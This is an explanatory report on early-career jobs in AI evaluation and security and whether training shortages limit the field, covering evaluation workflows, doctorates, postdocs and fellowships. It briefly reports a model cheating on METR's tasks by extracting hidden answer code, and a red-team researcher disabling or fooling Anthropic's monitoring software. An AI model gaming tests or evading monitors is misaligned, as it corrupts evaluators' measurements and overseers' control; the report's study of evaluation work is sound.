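# Early-career workers in AI evaluation and security, and whether training shortages limit the field

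## The jobs in AI evaluation and security, and how to tell what limits them

AI evaluation is structured testing of what an AI model can do, tends to do, or could be misused for. Red-teaming, which is closely related, means testing a system by trying to make it fail or misbehave, as an adversary would. AI companies use the results of these tests when deciding whether to release a model and with what safeguards. AI security is the related work of protecting models, their data and the systems they run on from theft, tampering and attack.

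Few people do this work, and many of them are new to it. Here, an early-career worker is someone within about five years of entering the field who is a doctoral student, a postdoc (a researcher on a fixed-term contract after a doctorate, usually in a professor's group), a fellow on a short research programme or a junior employee. Some newcomers are harder to classify because they have experience from elsewhere. For example, when METR, a non-profit evaluator, advertised for an engineer to run the cloud systems behind its tests, it required eight years of cloud experience and listed familiarity with AI safety as a plus, so the person hired might be new to the field but would hardly be junior (METR, 2026).

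Five kinds of organization employ people in AI evaluation and security. AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have their own evaluation and security teams. Non-profits such as METR test models from outside those companies. Governments run institutes, including the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Assurance firms are paid to measure and report whether a system meets stated requirements, through audits, certification and testing. Universities employ doctoral students and postdocs who work on methods.

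### One evaluation from start to finish

In June 2026, METR published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's new flagship model. Evaluation reports rarely list who did which part, so job ads are the best guide to how junior and senior staff divide the work.

The work starts with a threat model, an account of how a model's abilities could lead to harm. In the Sol evaluation, METR (2026) asked mainly whether the model could fully automate AI research and development. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, describes mapping the path from a measurable skill, such as coding, to a real harm, such as an attack on infrastructure. The institute aims to decide in advance which test results would count as crossing a danger threshold. A junior can gather background material for this, but senior staff need to make the judgements, which require knowledge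 of a particular danger and sometimes secret information about attackers. An error at this stage makes every later score irrelevant.

Task designers turn the threat model into tasks a model can attempt. METR evaluated Sol with a suite of software tasks that it had enlarged in January from 170 to 228 (METR, 2026). The number of tasks that take eight hours or longer rose from 14 to 31. From the results, METR calculates a time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. METR's *Task Development Engineer* describes a contract job building new tasks, checking that old ones are solvable and correctly specified, and "baselining" them, which means measuring how humans perform. A beginner could do parts of this under review, but METR wants several years of software engineering and experience building hard evaluations. Choosing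 which tasks to build is more senior work. In an older advertisement for someone to lead task development, METR wanted a person who could weigh how informative an evaluation is against the difficulty of building it and the effort of running it.

Next, the team runs the model and tries to draw out its best performance, a process called elicitation. OpenAI gave METR the final version of Sol, a "railfree" version, the model's raw chain of thought (the text it produces while reasoning) and a guide to setting up the agent software. Evaluators typically improve the prompts, give the model tools such as a command line, and keep the best of several attempts. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research showing that such methods can improve performance as much as five to twenty times more training compute would, so a careless run can make a dangerous model look harmless.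 The institute calls elicitation "part science, part craft" and spent two months turning its own practice into a checklist that includes setting a baseline, running a pilot, fixing gross failures and reporting negative results.

Elicitation experiments seem the most natural work for a junior, with a senior colleague judging whether the team has pushed the model hard enough, but the division isn't always that neat. METR evidently regards running evaluations as work for strong engineers. Its *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* role pays $286,000 to $503,000 for running models on tasks, checking the results, building better software and writing up the findings.

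Scoring is often mechanical. In its UK AISI's *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard*, the institute recommends a plain pass or fail as the main measure for each task. With Sol the mechanical part gave out. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup, for example by extracting hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR could treat the cheating in three ways:

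| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the suite's reliable range |

A junior worker with a written definition of cheating can read transcripts and flag the runs that meet it. But METR's estimate varied by a factor of more than twenty depending on how it treated the flagged runs, and it concluded that none of the figures was a robust measurement. More people reading transcripts would not have solved this. Once METR discarded the cheating attempts, several of its most informative long tasks had no data left. The remedy for that is more long tasks, or tasks that are harder to cheat on.

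METR therefore relied on other evidence, namely benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend, and judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art. Under a non-disclosure agreement, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post. METR changed no conclusions as a result, but it warned readers not to mistake the evaluation for formal oversight. Two weeks later, in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI placed Sol in its "High" risk category for cybersecurity and for biology and chemistry, but below that category for AI self-improvement.

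Interpretation and negotiation of this kind need senior people, usually working against a deadline. UK AISI does some of this work before the model arrives by having its research directors and outside advisers review the methods and even a draft of the report. It estimates that automated testing then takes one to two weeks, including the report, while full expert red-teaming or studies with human participants can take several weeks.

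Written guidance helps a newcomer with only some of these steps. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a US government draft from January 2026, covers choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results, but only for automated tests. NAAIMES (2026), the international network of government AI institutes, left building evaluations and interpreting results out of its best-practice document. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) offers a detailed checklist for the report itself, including which results would rule a dangerous capability in or out and whether anyone disagreed about the interpretation. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) gathered 730 recommendations from 52 studies and found that they focused far more on design and reporting than on execution. A novice can therefore find plenty of advice about what a good test should look like, but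 must still work out whether a particular test measures the danger it is supposed to measure. People mostly learn to do that from someone who has done it before.

### Red-teaming and security

Red-teaming is less scripted. UK AISI's experts either test whether a model will help with defined steps of a task such as committing a crime, or give it a broad goal, such as making a lot of money, and see how far it gets. For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in or close to red-teaming jobs in China. Their average age was 26, and more than half had done the work for less than a year. One described a day of reading about new threats, planning tests with colleagues, simulating attacks, analysing the system's responses and writing up improvements. Another worked on a team of four who each monitored an assigned list of keywords and never discussed any wider goal. Interviewees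 gave vague and inconsistent answers when asked whom the testing was meant to protect, which suggests that nobody senior had settled the question. The sample is small, comes from one country and grew through personal contacts, so it is a poor guide to the age of red-teamers elsewhere.

In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) want a much broader team, with technical staff looking for weaknesses in the model and policy experts, ethicists and domain specialists looking for problems in how it is used. But a single person with unusual access can also find a great deal. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a researcher who spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort.

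Securing a developer's systems is closer to ordinary information security, except that a thief may want the model itself. Juniors typically watch alerts, review accounts and keep machines up to date. Senior staff decide who can access what and take charge when something goes wrong. Outside evaluators need securing too, because they hold keys to developers' models. After someone stole one of its keys, METR (2026) alerted the AI company concerned, had a security consultancy check its findings, and used both staff and AI agents to search for further compromise. It then tightened its rules on where credentials may be kept, set up security reviews for applications that researchers put online, and worked to reduce useless alerts. The first two changes are policy decisions, while tuning alerts is the sort of job a junior can learn on.

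These jobs draw on several labour markets, so the field can easily have too many workers of one kind and too few of another. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) matches machine-learning engineers to benchmark tests, subject experts to adversarial tests, security professionals to security audits and social scientists to studies of wider impact. It assumes that some audits could need up to a dozen people for a single threat.

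### Shortage, mismatch and missing money

Economists define a labour shortage narrowly, as a situation in which employers cannot fill posts at the going wage and are bidding it up. Higher pay normally ends the shortage by attracting workers and discouraging some employers from hiring, but this can be slow where training takes years, as it does for a doctorate. If posts stay empty while pay stays flat, the more likely explanation is that employers cannot pay more or would rather wait.

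In a skills mismatch, enough people want the work at the going wage, but they lack the particular skills employers need, so a post can attract hundreds of applications and stay empty. Training helps only if it teaches the missing skills. There may also be too few funded posts. Capable people then outnumber jobs, employers have no reason to raise pay, and further training adds to the number of qualified people looking for work.

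People call all three conditions a "talent shortage". The bottleneck is what matters for policy. It is the input that would raise the field's output if it increased while the other inputs stayed fixed.

### The five-input test

The field needs trained people, supervisors, funded posts, access to models, and computing power, and whichever is scarcest limits how much work it can do. Stein and colleagues use a similar list for auditors, but they group staff, money and computing under "resources". This section lists them separately because a training programme directly supplies only staff.

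| Input | Evidence that it binds | Evidence against |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained people | Funded posts stay open at rising pay while supervisors have time to spare | Employers turn away candidates who pass their tests |
| Supervisors | Employers with money and good applicants hold back from hiring juniors, and hire more once senior staff arrive | Senior staff could take on more juniors but find none |
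| Funded posts | Good candidates get no offer for lack of budget, and hiring jumps after a grant | Budgets for staff go unspent |
| Access to models | A team stands ready, but the developer withholds the model, the time or the information that the test needs | The team has full access and still cannot run the test |
| Computing power | A team drops tasks, repeat runs or elicitation because of cost | Computing credits go unused |

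An invented example shows why the distinction matters. Two evaluators each have money for twelve juniors and have filled six of the posts. One evaluation occupies three juniors and one supervisor for three months, and both organisations have enough models and computing power for four evaluations in that time. If J is the number of juniors in post, S the supervisors and P the funded junior posts, then the number of evaluations each can do in three months is

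min(J/3, S, P/3, 4).

The first evaluator has four supervisors but only six juniors, which limits it to two evaluations. If a course trains three more people it can hire, it can do three evaluations. The second evaluator also has six juniors but only one supervisor, so it can do only one evaluation. Hiring three more juniors wouldn't change that, but with a second supervisor it could do two evaluations with the six juniors it already has.

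Real organisations are more flexible than this. A team short of staff can fall back on automated tests. A supervisor can take on too many juniors, which maintains the number of reports but increases errors. Trained people also eventually become supervisors, so a course that does nothing for the second evaluator this year might help it in five years.

If an evaluator relies on a developer for both model access and computing power, one decision by that developer can loosen both limits. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen model evaluations from March 2023 to September 2026. Twelve were partnerships with the developer, and the other three covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen that anyone can download. METR takes no payment for this work, but companies have supplied it with both model access and tokens, the units in which they meter use of a model.

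### Why the usual evidence is weak

Vacancy counts are the easiest figures to collect, but they don't show whether more trainees would help an employer. In the invented example, both evaluators each advertise six vacancies, though trainees would help only one of them. Counting real listings can also overstate or understate the number of open jobs. In 2026, METR's job feed still carried a general "expression of interest" listing from January 2023 for no particular job, while a single advertisement from March 2026 covered several kinds of research job.

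Application numbers measure interest. METR, for example, encourages people to apply even if their background seems a poor fit, because it would rather read too many applications than miss someone good. The share of applicants who pass a work test would be a much better measure of the supply of qualified candidates, but employers rarely publish it.

An employer who says "we can't find people" may mean people who will accept the salary offered, who have eight years' experience, or who have the right to work in the country. Employers also have a reason to report a shortage, since they gain if somebody else pays for the training. Even very high pay doesn't by itself show that there is one. METR's range for technical staff in March 2026 ran from about $286,000 to $503,000, with more on offer for exceptional researchers, but a shortage in the economists' sense requires rising pay, and one advertisement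 shows pay at only one point in time. Between March and June METR hired staff, including people straight out of leading doctoral programmes, and it credited generous donors and strong interest from candidates. For those months, funding looks at least as important as the supply of people.

The case for a training shortage is stronger when jobs stay open for months, pay offers rise, few applicants pass the tests, and the employer has enough money and supervisors to take on more people.

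## Up to 2023: doctorates, postdocs and the first claims of a shortage

The career path in AI evaluation came from computer science. A student takes a bachelor's degree, then a doctorate that usually lasts five or six years in the US, and then joins a company or stays at a university. People who hope to become professors often work as postdocs first. The Daily Princetonian (2025) found that more than half of the job openings at Princeton were for postdocs or similar researchers, who typically stay for one to three years, while fewer than 16% were for professors. Someone who follows the whole route is about thirty before they hold a permanent job.

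Most people with a computing doctorate do not take a postdoc. *Computer and information sciences research doctorate recipients, postgraduation plans*, a table from the US government's National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), covers 2,256 people who finished in 2024. About 20% had a postdoc lined up, 57% had a job, and 22% were still looking for work or further study.

Computing therefore has very few postdocs. NCSES's *Computer and information sciences postdoctoral appointee and doctorate-holding nonfaculty researcher demographics* counts 987 in the US in 2023, at 132 institutions. That was 1.5% of the 65,850 postdocs that NCSES's *Postdoctoral Appointments Rise While Graduate Enrollment Slows* reports for all the fields it surveys. Only 38% of the computing postdocs were US citizens or permanent residents, which matters for evaluation work that needs a security clearance.

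Pay is an obvious reason to skip the postdoc. In NCSES's *Expected Median Salaries for Doctorate Recipients Are Highest in the Industry Sector*, people who finished computing doctorates in 2024 expected median salaries of $70,000 as postdocs, $100,000 in other academic jobs and $180,000 in industry. "Industry" here includes government and non-profits, so it covers evaluators such as METR. The bottom of METR's advertised range for technical staff in 2026, about $286,000, was about four times the postdoc figure. The Computing Research Association's *Faculty Salaries* gives a similar median for postdocs, $66,504, and $131,032 for assistant professors, but both are nine-month salaries. Wealthier universities can offer more, and Princeton's AI laboratory advertised a postdoc at $100,000 with access to its own cluster of graphics processors, the chips that run AI models.

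### Where new AI doctorates go

In 2010, new AI PhD graduates in the US and Canada split almost evenly between companies and universities. By 2022, more than three quarters went to companies. The figures below come from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) and exclude the few graduates who were self-employed, unemployed or doing something else.

| Year | Industry | Academia | Government | Industry's share of the three |
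| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2010 | 76 | 72 | 6 | 49% |
| 2022 | 280 | 79 | 3 | 77% |
| 2024 | 288 | 145 | 9 | 65% |

Between 2022 and 2024 the yearly total grew by 80, and universities took 66 of the extra graduates. Stanford HAI says this challenges the view that academia is losing its experts. But the return to universities may have been brief. The Computing Research Association's *Doctoral Programs* is a year newer and covers all of computing. In the US departments it tracks over time, industry's share fell to 54.8% in 2024 and then rose again to 61.4% in 2025, while academia's fell from 40.1% to 33.1%.

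The number of AI doctorates depends heavily on which degrees are counted. Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025) gives 4,854 for 2022, more than ten times Stanford HAI's figure, because it includes every "AI-relevant" doctorate in mathematics and computer science. The two sources give similar shares going to the private sector in 2023, with 70% in Fortune and 72% when calculated from Stanford HAI's numbers.

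The underlying surveys are good by the standards of labour-market data. According to the National Academies' *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025), more than 90% of new doctorate recipients answer the government survey, and 73% of US departments on average answer the Computing Research Association's. But departments often lose track of their graduates. In 2025 they did not know what 578 of 2,093 new US doctorate recipients did next.

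### People rather than money

The claim that AI safety lacks people more than money developed in the effective altruism movement, whose donors funded much of the field's early work. From the mid-2010s, the movement's career advisers reasoned that donors had more money available than good projects to fund, so another capable researcher would help more than another grant. Rough estimates put the field at about 30 full-time technical researchers in 2017 and 50 in 2020.

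A small headcount is weak evidence of a shortage of people, since a field with few funded posts will also employ few people. The claim that the field had enough money also dated quickly. In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and the field lost a large new funder. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) listed both inadequate funding and a shortage of skilled researchers as limits on progress. The claim about people has since become narrower. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what employers and training programmes have published, describes a good supply of young technical researchers but too few senior ones to guide them.

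The US government heard claims of a shortage of people to test AI in 2023, when NTIA, the agency that advises the president on telecommunications, asked for public comments on AI accountability. In its later report, NTIA concluded that the supply of capable evaluators was lagging behind the technology. It wanted more investment in training students for this work, in subjects from applied statistics to the humanities.

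NTIA had little evidence of a shortage. It cites a comment from the IAPP, a professional association that sells training and certificates, for the claim that there is a "substantial gap" between the demand for responsible-AI experts and the number of people ready to do the work. It cites Anthropic for the claim that talent is concentrated inside private laboratories. It gives no figures for either claim. It also suggests that market demand could convince students that AI assurance is a viable career, which would mean that the jobs have to come first. Some of the obstacles it describes are unrelated to training, such as non-disclosure agreements that stop red-teamers from sharing what they find, and computing power that is held mostly by the largest companies and a few elite universities.

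### Counting the field

The best-known headcount dates from 2022 and came to about 400 people, roughly 300 in technical research and 100 in governance and other non-technical work. Its author listed organisations and estimated the full-time staff of each from web pages, conversations with employees, authorship of online posts and LinkedIn. Adding up the low and high estimates for each organisation gave a range of 140 to 761. Readers soon found that the first version counted some people twice, as authors on a research forum and again at their employers, and included staff at several policy institutes who mostly worked on other things. The author corrected many of these mistakes.

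In a comment on *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, an online discussion of that figure, the same author gives a 2025 recount of about 600 full-time equivalents (FTEs, each one person's work for a year) in technical work and 500 in non-technical work. The author suspected that university safety research had grown faster than the new organisations, in which case the true number could be much higher.

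For the recount, the author used an AI research tool to find organisations and estimated staff numbers from their websites. This too produced both overcounts and undercounts. The technical list includes Apart Research twice, once with 10 staff and once with 40. It has 10 staff at a Berkeley centre where a staff member estimated about 18, and it omits many Chinese groups. The non-technical list has 25 staff at a Cambridge centre, but someone who works there thought perhaps a quarter of them worked on the relevant risks.

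Only a small part of the total is evaluation or security. The recount lists three organisations under evaluation: UK AISI with 50 FTEs, METR with 31, and Apollo Research, another non-profit that tests models, with 19. Five small organisations under AI security add 21, bringing the count to about 120 people. This excludes the evaluation and security teams inside AI companies, because the list puts each company under a single heading. Those teams are hard to count from outside. In a newspaper column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) suggested that everyone working on safety at the AI companies might fit on one transatlantic flight, but the count depends on whether red-teamers, content moderators and policy staff are all included.

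The technical count doubled in three years, so employers evidently found about 300 more people when they had the money to pay them. But all these figures count only filled posts, so they don't show how many more people employers would have hired if the candidates had existed.

### The case that postdocs are the bottleneck

One explanation for a shortage of people is that universities lack the staff to train them. On this account, a professor with a large group and a teaching load cannot check every student's experiments, so postdocs supervise the students day to day. Postdocs also build the group's evaluation software and maintain it after the student who started it leaves. Universities fund few of these posts, each lasting only about one to three years, and anyone good enough to hold one can earn far more at a company. The group therefore cannot take on more students, and the postdoc who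 might have become a professor leaves before training anyone.

NTIA accepted that talent had moved into private laboratories. It proposed training more students and made no special case for postdocs. Fortune reported fears of an academic brain drain as companies tried to recruit people with new doctorates. There was also wider alarm about postdocs across the sciences, mostly in biology and medicine. In 2022 the number of US citizens and permanent residents in postdoctoral posts fell by about 8%, the largest yearly drop since the government's records began in 1980, and several groups urged more support for postdocs. The alarm has since eased, because the total number of postdocs across all fields reached a record 69,877 in 2024.

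The first step, day-to-day supervision, looks doubtful for computing as a whole. The 54 US departments that reported postdoc salaries to the Computing Research Association in 2025 had 376 postdocs, or about seven each. The average department in its doctoral survey had 135 doctoral students. Even if every department had seven postdocs, each postdoc would have to look after about nineteen students, so professors and older students must be doing most of the supervising. A particular AI safety group could be quite different. In a group with one postdoc and five students, losing the postdoc might well stall the work of all five.

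Postdocs surely maintain some evaluation software, but other people can do it too. METR pays engineers and contractors to build and check its tasks, and UK AISI's staff wrote Inspect, an open-source package for running evaluations. Universities can also employ nonfaculty researchers who are not postdocs. The number of these researchers grew by 18.5% across all fields between 2020 and 2024, compared with 6.4% for postdocs, according to NCSES's *Postdoc and nonfaculty researcher employment, by field*. Their median pay in computing departments is $126,250, nearly twice that of postdocs. For a tool that has to work for ten years, hiring one of them may still be better value than hiring a series of postdocs who each leave after two.

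The next two steps of the argument are well supported. The posts are few and short, and companies pay much more. But in the departments that the Computing Research Association tracks over time, computer science doctorates rose by 51% between 2020 and 2025, to a record 1,351. Total doctoral enrolment in the subject also reached a record. If these conditions had stopped academic groups from growing, the number of doctorates should have stagnated.

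If there is a problem, it started more recently. The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* found that new computer science doctoral enrolment fell by 15% in 2025. It also found 6.6% fewer assistant professors and 5.4% fewer full professors than a year earlier, although departments expected to hire more assistant professors the following year. Between 2022 and 2025, applications rose by 44% from domestic students and by 88% from international students. One person can apply to many departments, and the figures don't measure the quality of applicants. Still, falling enrolment and rising applications look more like a lack of money or professors than a lack of people who want to do a doctorate.

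### Do evaluators need more doctorates and postdocs?

A shortage of people with doctorates would hurt only the evaluation organisations that want to hire them. METR has hired people straight out of leading doctoral programmes, but it emphasises practical experience when advertising for engineers and task designers. Although METR is only one employer, its requirements suggest that a doctorate matters more for designing evaluations and interpreting the results than for building and running the infrastructure.

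The standard statistics do not separate out postdocs working on AI evaluation and security. NCSES counts postdocs by broad discipline, and the Computing Research Association's *Faculty Growth & Attrition* treats them as one departmental role among several. The 2025 recount of AI safety staff attributes about a fifth of its technical FTEs to university groups, but it gives one number for each group and doesn't distinguish postdocs from students. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has analysed US job postings up to February 2026, but its definition of AI development covers people who design, train, fine-tune, scale and deploy systems and doesn't mention those who test them.

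These datasets don't show whether academic evaluation groups are small because universities fund few posts or because candidates turn the posts down. Salary data from the Computing Research Association offer some hints that money is the problem. If departments were competing hard for scarce postdocs, new recruits should be getting unusually good offers, but the median salary for newly hired postdocs was $63,004, slightly below the median for all postdocs. This is only weak evidence, because the two figures come from different sets of departments and pay usually rises with time in a job. Departments might also want to offer more but be unable to, in which case they need bigger salary budgets.

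Academic fellowships could provide a better test. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, has funded doctoral students and postdocs working on AI safety, and Princeton's AI postdoc is a comparable university post. The test is how many qualified people applied to each and whether the funder filled every place. These two measures can conflict. Many short research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, yet many also take fewer people than they have room for. The review suggests that selection is partly to blame, because staff with thousands of applications can give little time to each.

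### The 2025 expert survey

O'Brien and colleagues considered the question in terms of research funding. They invited 515 researchers to rate areas of AI reliability and security, and 53 did so between December 2024 and March 2025. Each person rated the areas they knew, from a list of 105, on five-point scales for importance and tractability. The importance rating was how strongly they agreed that solving an area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic impact. The tractability rating was how strongly they agreed that another $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. Each area's score, out of 25, was the product of its two average ratings.

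Evaluation ranked near the top. Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers scored 20.2 and tests of cyber capabilities 19.1, although only three or four people rated each. Several security areas were rated important but less tractable. Controlling access to AI systems and hardening their interfaces got 4.75 for importance and only 2.75 for tractability, so the four people who rated that area doubted that $10 million would achieve much. The ratings don't show whether they thought it needed more people, more time or a much larger budget.

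Respondents could also describe the obstacles in their own words. Of the 31 who favoured the top-ranked approaches, most of which involve testing for dangerous capabilities, five wrote that the main bottleneck was a lack of funding for top talent. This is a shortage of money rather than of talent, since it implies that the right people exist but are being paid by other employers.

The survey report discusses limited talent most directly in its policy section, where O'Brien and colleagues suggest that some areas may receive too little money because there are too few specialists to do good research in them. This is their own reasoning, since the survey didn't measure the supply of specialists. They also suggest scarce funds, poor coordination between funders and restricted access to advanced models as possible causes.

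They propose scholarships and research grants for undergraduate and graduate students in AI as a long-term measure. A student who started a doctorate on such a scholarship in autumn 2026 would finish in 2031 or 2032, and would need a professor with room for another student. Their short-term proposals are easier routes for top international researchers to work in the US, and scholarships for people to study specific critical areas of reliability and security. They don't say how long that study should last, so the scholarships could fund either a few months of retraining or a degree.

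## Since 2021: short courses and fellowships compared with degrees

A doctorate takes five or six years, so organisations that wanted more AI safety researchers sooner had to train them some other way. AI Safety Camp, which dates from 2018, appears to be the oldest such programme, and most of the larger ones started in 2021 or later. The four main kinds are intensive bootcamps, full-time fellowships with a mentor, part-time research projects and introductory courses. Donors and AI companies pay for most of them, so participants usually pay nothing. One exception is the University of Warwick's *AI Security Safety Bootcamp 2026* (2026), an eight-week course that costs £3,000.

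### Bootcamps

ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, runs a five-week course in London for just under 30 people at a time. It drew its early curriculum from a deep-learning course by Jacob Hilton and a bootcamp run by Redwood Research, a non-profit laboratory. Participants hear a lecture in the morning and then program in pairs, with help from teaching assistants. The first week, which is optional, covers the basics of neural networks. In the second week, participants build a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, and study how it works inside. The third week covers reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs, and the fourth covers evaluations. In the last week, participants do a short project of their own and hear talks about careers.

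The evaluation week covers several of the steps that METR and UK AISI follow. Participants write a threat model, generate test questions with a language model, run tests in Inspect and build an agent that can use tools. The 26 people who finished the course in June 2026 rated their knowledge of evaluations at an average of 3.7 out of 10 before the course and 7.3 after it (ARENA, 2026), but only one of them named the evaluation week as their favourite part. On average they thought they could have learned the week's material alone in 1.3 weeks, compared with 3.3 weeks for reinforcement learning. Some wanted clearer guidance on what separates a strong evaluation from a weak one, including on baselines and statistical significance. A week is probably enough for a good programmer to learn how to build and run a test, but learning to judge whether the test is good takes longer.

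Applicants to ARENA take a coding test and an interview. According to *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026), they need to know Python and the foundations of linear algebra, calculus and probability, so ARENA does not teach most of the mathematics it uses. The whole curriculum is free online, and rejected applicants can work through it by themselves.

ARENA's grants give a rough idea of its cost per participant. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, gave it £245,895 in 2024 (Open Philanthropy, *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator*, 2024). If that paid for ARENA's fourth course, which had 33 participants, the cost was about £7,500 each. A grant of £817,200 followed (Open Philanthropy, *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator*, 2025). If that paid for the next three courses, which had 84 participants in total, the cost was about £9,700 each. Both estimates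 could be wrong if ARENA had other income or spent some of the money on its online materials.

### Fellowships with a mentor

MATS, a non-profit with offices in Berkeley and London, runs the largest research fellowship in the field. Each fellow spends 12 weeks on a project under a mentor, often from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Redwood Research, and has a research manager. For the cohort starting in January 2027, MATS is paying fellows $6,400 a month and covering housing, meals and travel. Fellows can apply to continue for another 6 to 12 months, and more than 80% of those who apply succeed. A fellow should leave with a finished piece of research and a mentor who can vouch for them.

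While raising money for 2026, Ryan Kidd of MATS put the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800. That figure is probably out of date, because MATS now offers a $19,200 stipend and a $24,000 computing budget, which together exceed it before any housing. It also covers only adding one person to a programme that already has offices and staff, so the average cost may be much higher. MATS's *Financial Transparency* lists at least $20.9 million in cash donations for 2025, which is over $100,000 per fellow at about 200 fellows a year, although some of the money probably paid for extensions and later cohorts.

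Other fellowships follow a similar pattern. At LASR Labs in London, small teams spend 13 weeks taking a project from first idea to publication, and each person gets £15,000. The Astra Fellowship in Berkeley lasts five months, pays $8,400 a month and requires no previous AI safety experience (both sets of terms come from Larkin's list). According to the Longterm Wiki, a machine-written reference site, Anthropic's fellowship lasts six months and the company has hired more than 40% of its fellows full-time. Those figures need checking, but a company that trains people on its own problems is well placed to hire the best of them.

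Selection for MATS takes several months. MATS (2026) describes how it chose its summer 2026 cohort from about 2,200 applicants. A language model first screened out people who clearly fell short. The largest group, who wanted to do experimental work, then received a score that gave half the weight to research skills, 35% to technical skills and 15% to soft skills. About 600 people then applied to particular mentors, who ranked those they wanted. MATS made about 120 offers and put another 63 people on a waiting list.

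This process is better at ruling people out than at picking the best. Over three cohorts, a standard coding test predicted who would get in but barely correlated with mentors' later ratings. Everything MATS could extract from the applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in those ratings, depending on the cohort. These correlations would probably be higher if mentors also rated the weakest applicants, whom MATS rejects. Even so, applicants with similar rankings are hard to tell apart.

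### Part-time projects and introductory courses

SPAR participants do supervised research projects remotely over about three months, alongside a job or degree. The programme doesn't have to provide housing or desks, so it should be far cheaper per person than MATS. It is also easier to get into. According to a roadmap that Larkin cites, part-time remote programmes accept around 20% of applicants, while the selective full-time ones accept 3 to 10%. A good SPAR project can lead to a full-time fellowship, or help someone discover that they don't enjoy research before they commit to it full-time.

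BlueDot Impact teaches introductory courses, in which small groups read set material and discuss it with a facilitator over several weeks. Its 2022 course on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend, cost £440 per student and offered places to 342 of 450 applicants. Evaluating the applications took two people two weeks, and the organisers struggled to find enough facilitators. BlueDot has since automated most of the administration and recruited paid facilitators who each lead several groups. Someone who finishes such a course should be able to follow the main arguments and decide what to study next, but the course would not teach them to run an evaluation.

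### How many people finish

Research fellowships alone will produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*. The 2025 recount of the field found about 1,100 full-time equivalents, including both technical and non-technical roles. If both figures are roughly right, fellowships will produce about twice as many people in 2026 as the whole field employed in 2025.

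The true number of new people is smaller because some do more than one fellowship. Chris Clay examined the profiles of 647 people from nine fellowships for *Where do AI safety fellows go?* and found that 21.5% had done at least one other. At ERA, a ten-week fellowship in Cambridge, a fifth of alumni went on to another fellowship. Some people move to a more advanced programme, but others may be doing another fellowship for the funding until they find a job. Many fellows study AI governance or the inner workings of models and would need further training to work as evaluators.

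Demand for places has grown quickly. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* (2026) counts 878 completed applications for its seventh cohort and 2,210 for its tenth. ARENA had about 370 applications for its January 2026 course and 571 for its May course.

Many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, but rates vary among the best-known ones. MATS made offers to about 5% of applicants in summer 2026, and the 27 people who started ARENA's May course were also about 5% of its applicants. Pivotal, another research fellowship, typically accepts around 3%. The roadmap in Larkin's list gives a rate of about 1.6% for Anthropic's fellowship, from more than 2,000 applications.

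These percentages make the field look harder to enter than it is, because people apply to several programmes at once. Suppose 1,000 people each apply to five fellowships with 40 places each. Each fellowship accepts 4% of its applicants, but up to 200 people, or 20%, get a place somewhere. People also reapply. *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, published by MATS, found that 569 of the programme's summer 2026 applicants, or about 26%, had applied before.

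### What graduates do next

The most widely quoted result is that 80% of people who did MATS before 2025 now work on AI safety. The figure comes from MATS itself, and Kidd gives it without explaining how staff traced people or how they counted those they couldn't find. MATS has since reported a figure of 75% for everyone who finished before 2026. The rate could have dropped because jobs have become harder to get, or because the more recent alumni have had less time to find one.

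In an autumn 2025 survey of MATS alumni, over 90% of respondents in most cohorts said they worked at an AI safety organisation. The survey had 123 respondents, and Kidd gave the total number of alumni as 446 at around that time, so roughly three quarters did not take part. MATS (2026) warns that successful alumni were more likely to reply and treats the results as an upper bound.

Clay's compilation also gives a figure of about 80% across the nine fellowships, though he calls the result directional. He collected profiles from LinkedIn, used AI tools to extract the job histories and judged who counted as working in AI safety. He estimates that the profiles cover only a third to a half of all alumni, because the rest never listed their fellowship. People who have left the field have less reason to list it. If everyone missing had left, which is surely too pessimistic, the share still in the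 field would be between 27% and 40%.

ARENA has a better response rate, but it surveys people too early to learn much about their careers. All 26 who finished in June 2026 filled in questionnaires before the course and on its last day. Six had full-time jobs in AI safety starting within four months, and all six had received their offers before the course began. Another six were applying for particular jobs, and two of them credited contacts made during the course. Eight more were looking for work, and five planned to. In the previous cohort, ARENA (2026) counted four of 29 in a hiring process, one of them as a direct result of the course. A follow-up a year later would be much more useful, since neither report includes the outcomes of the applications.

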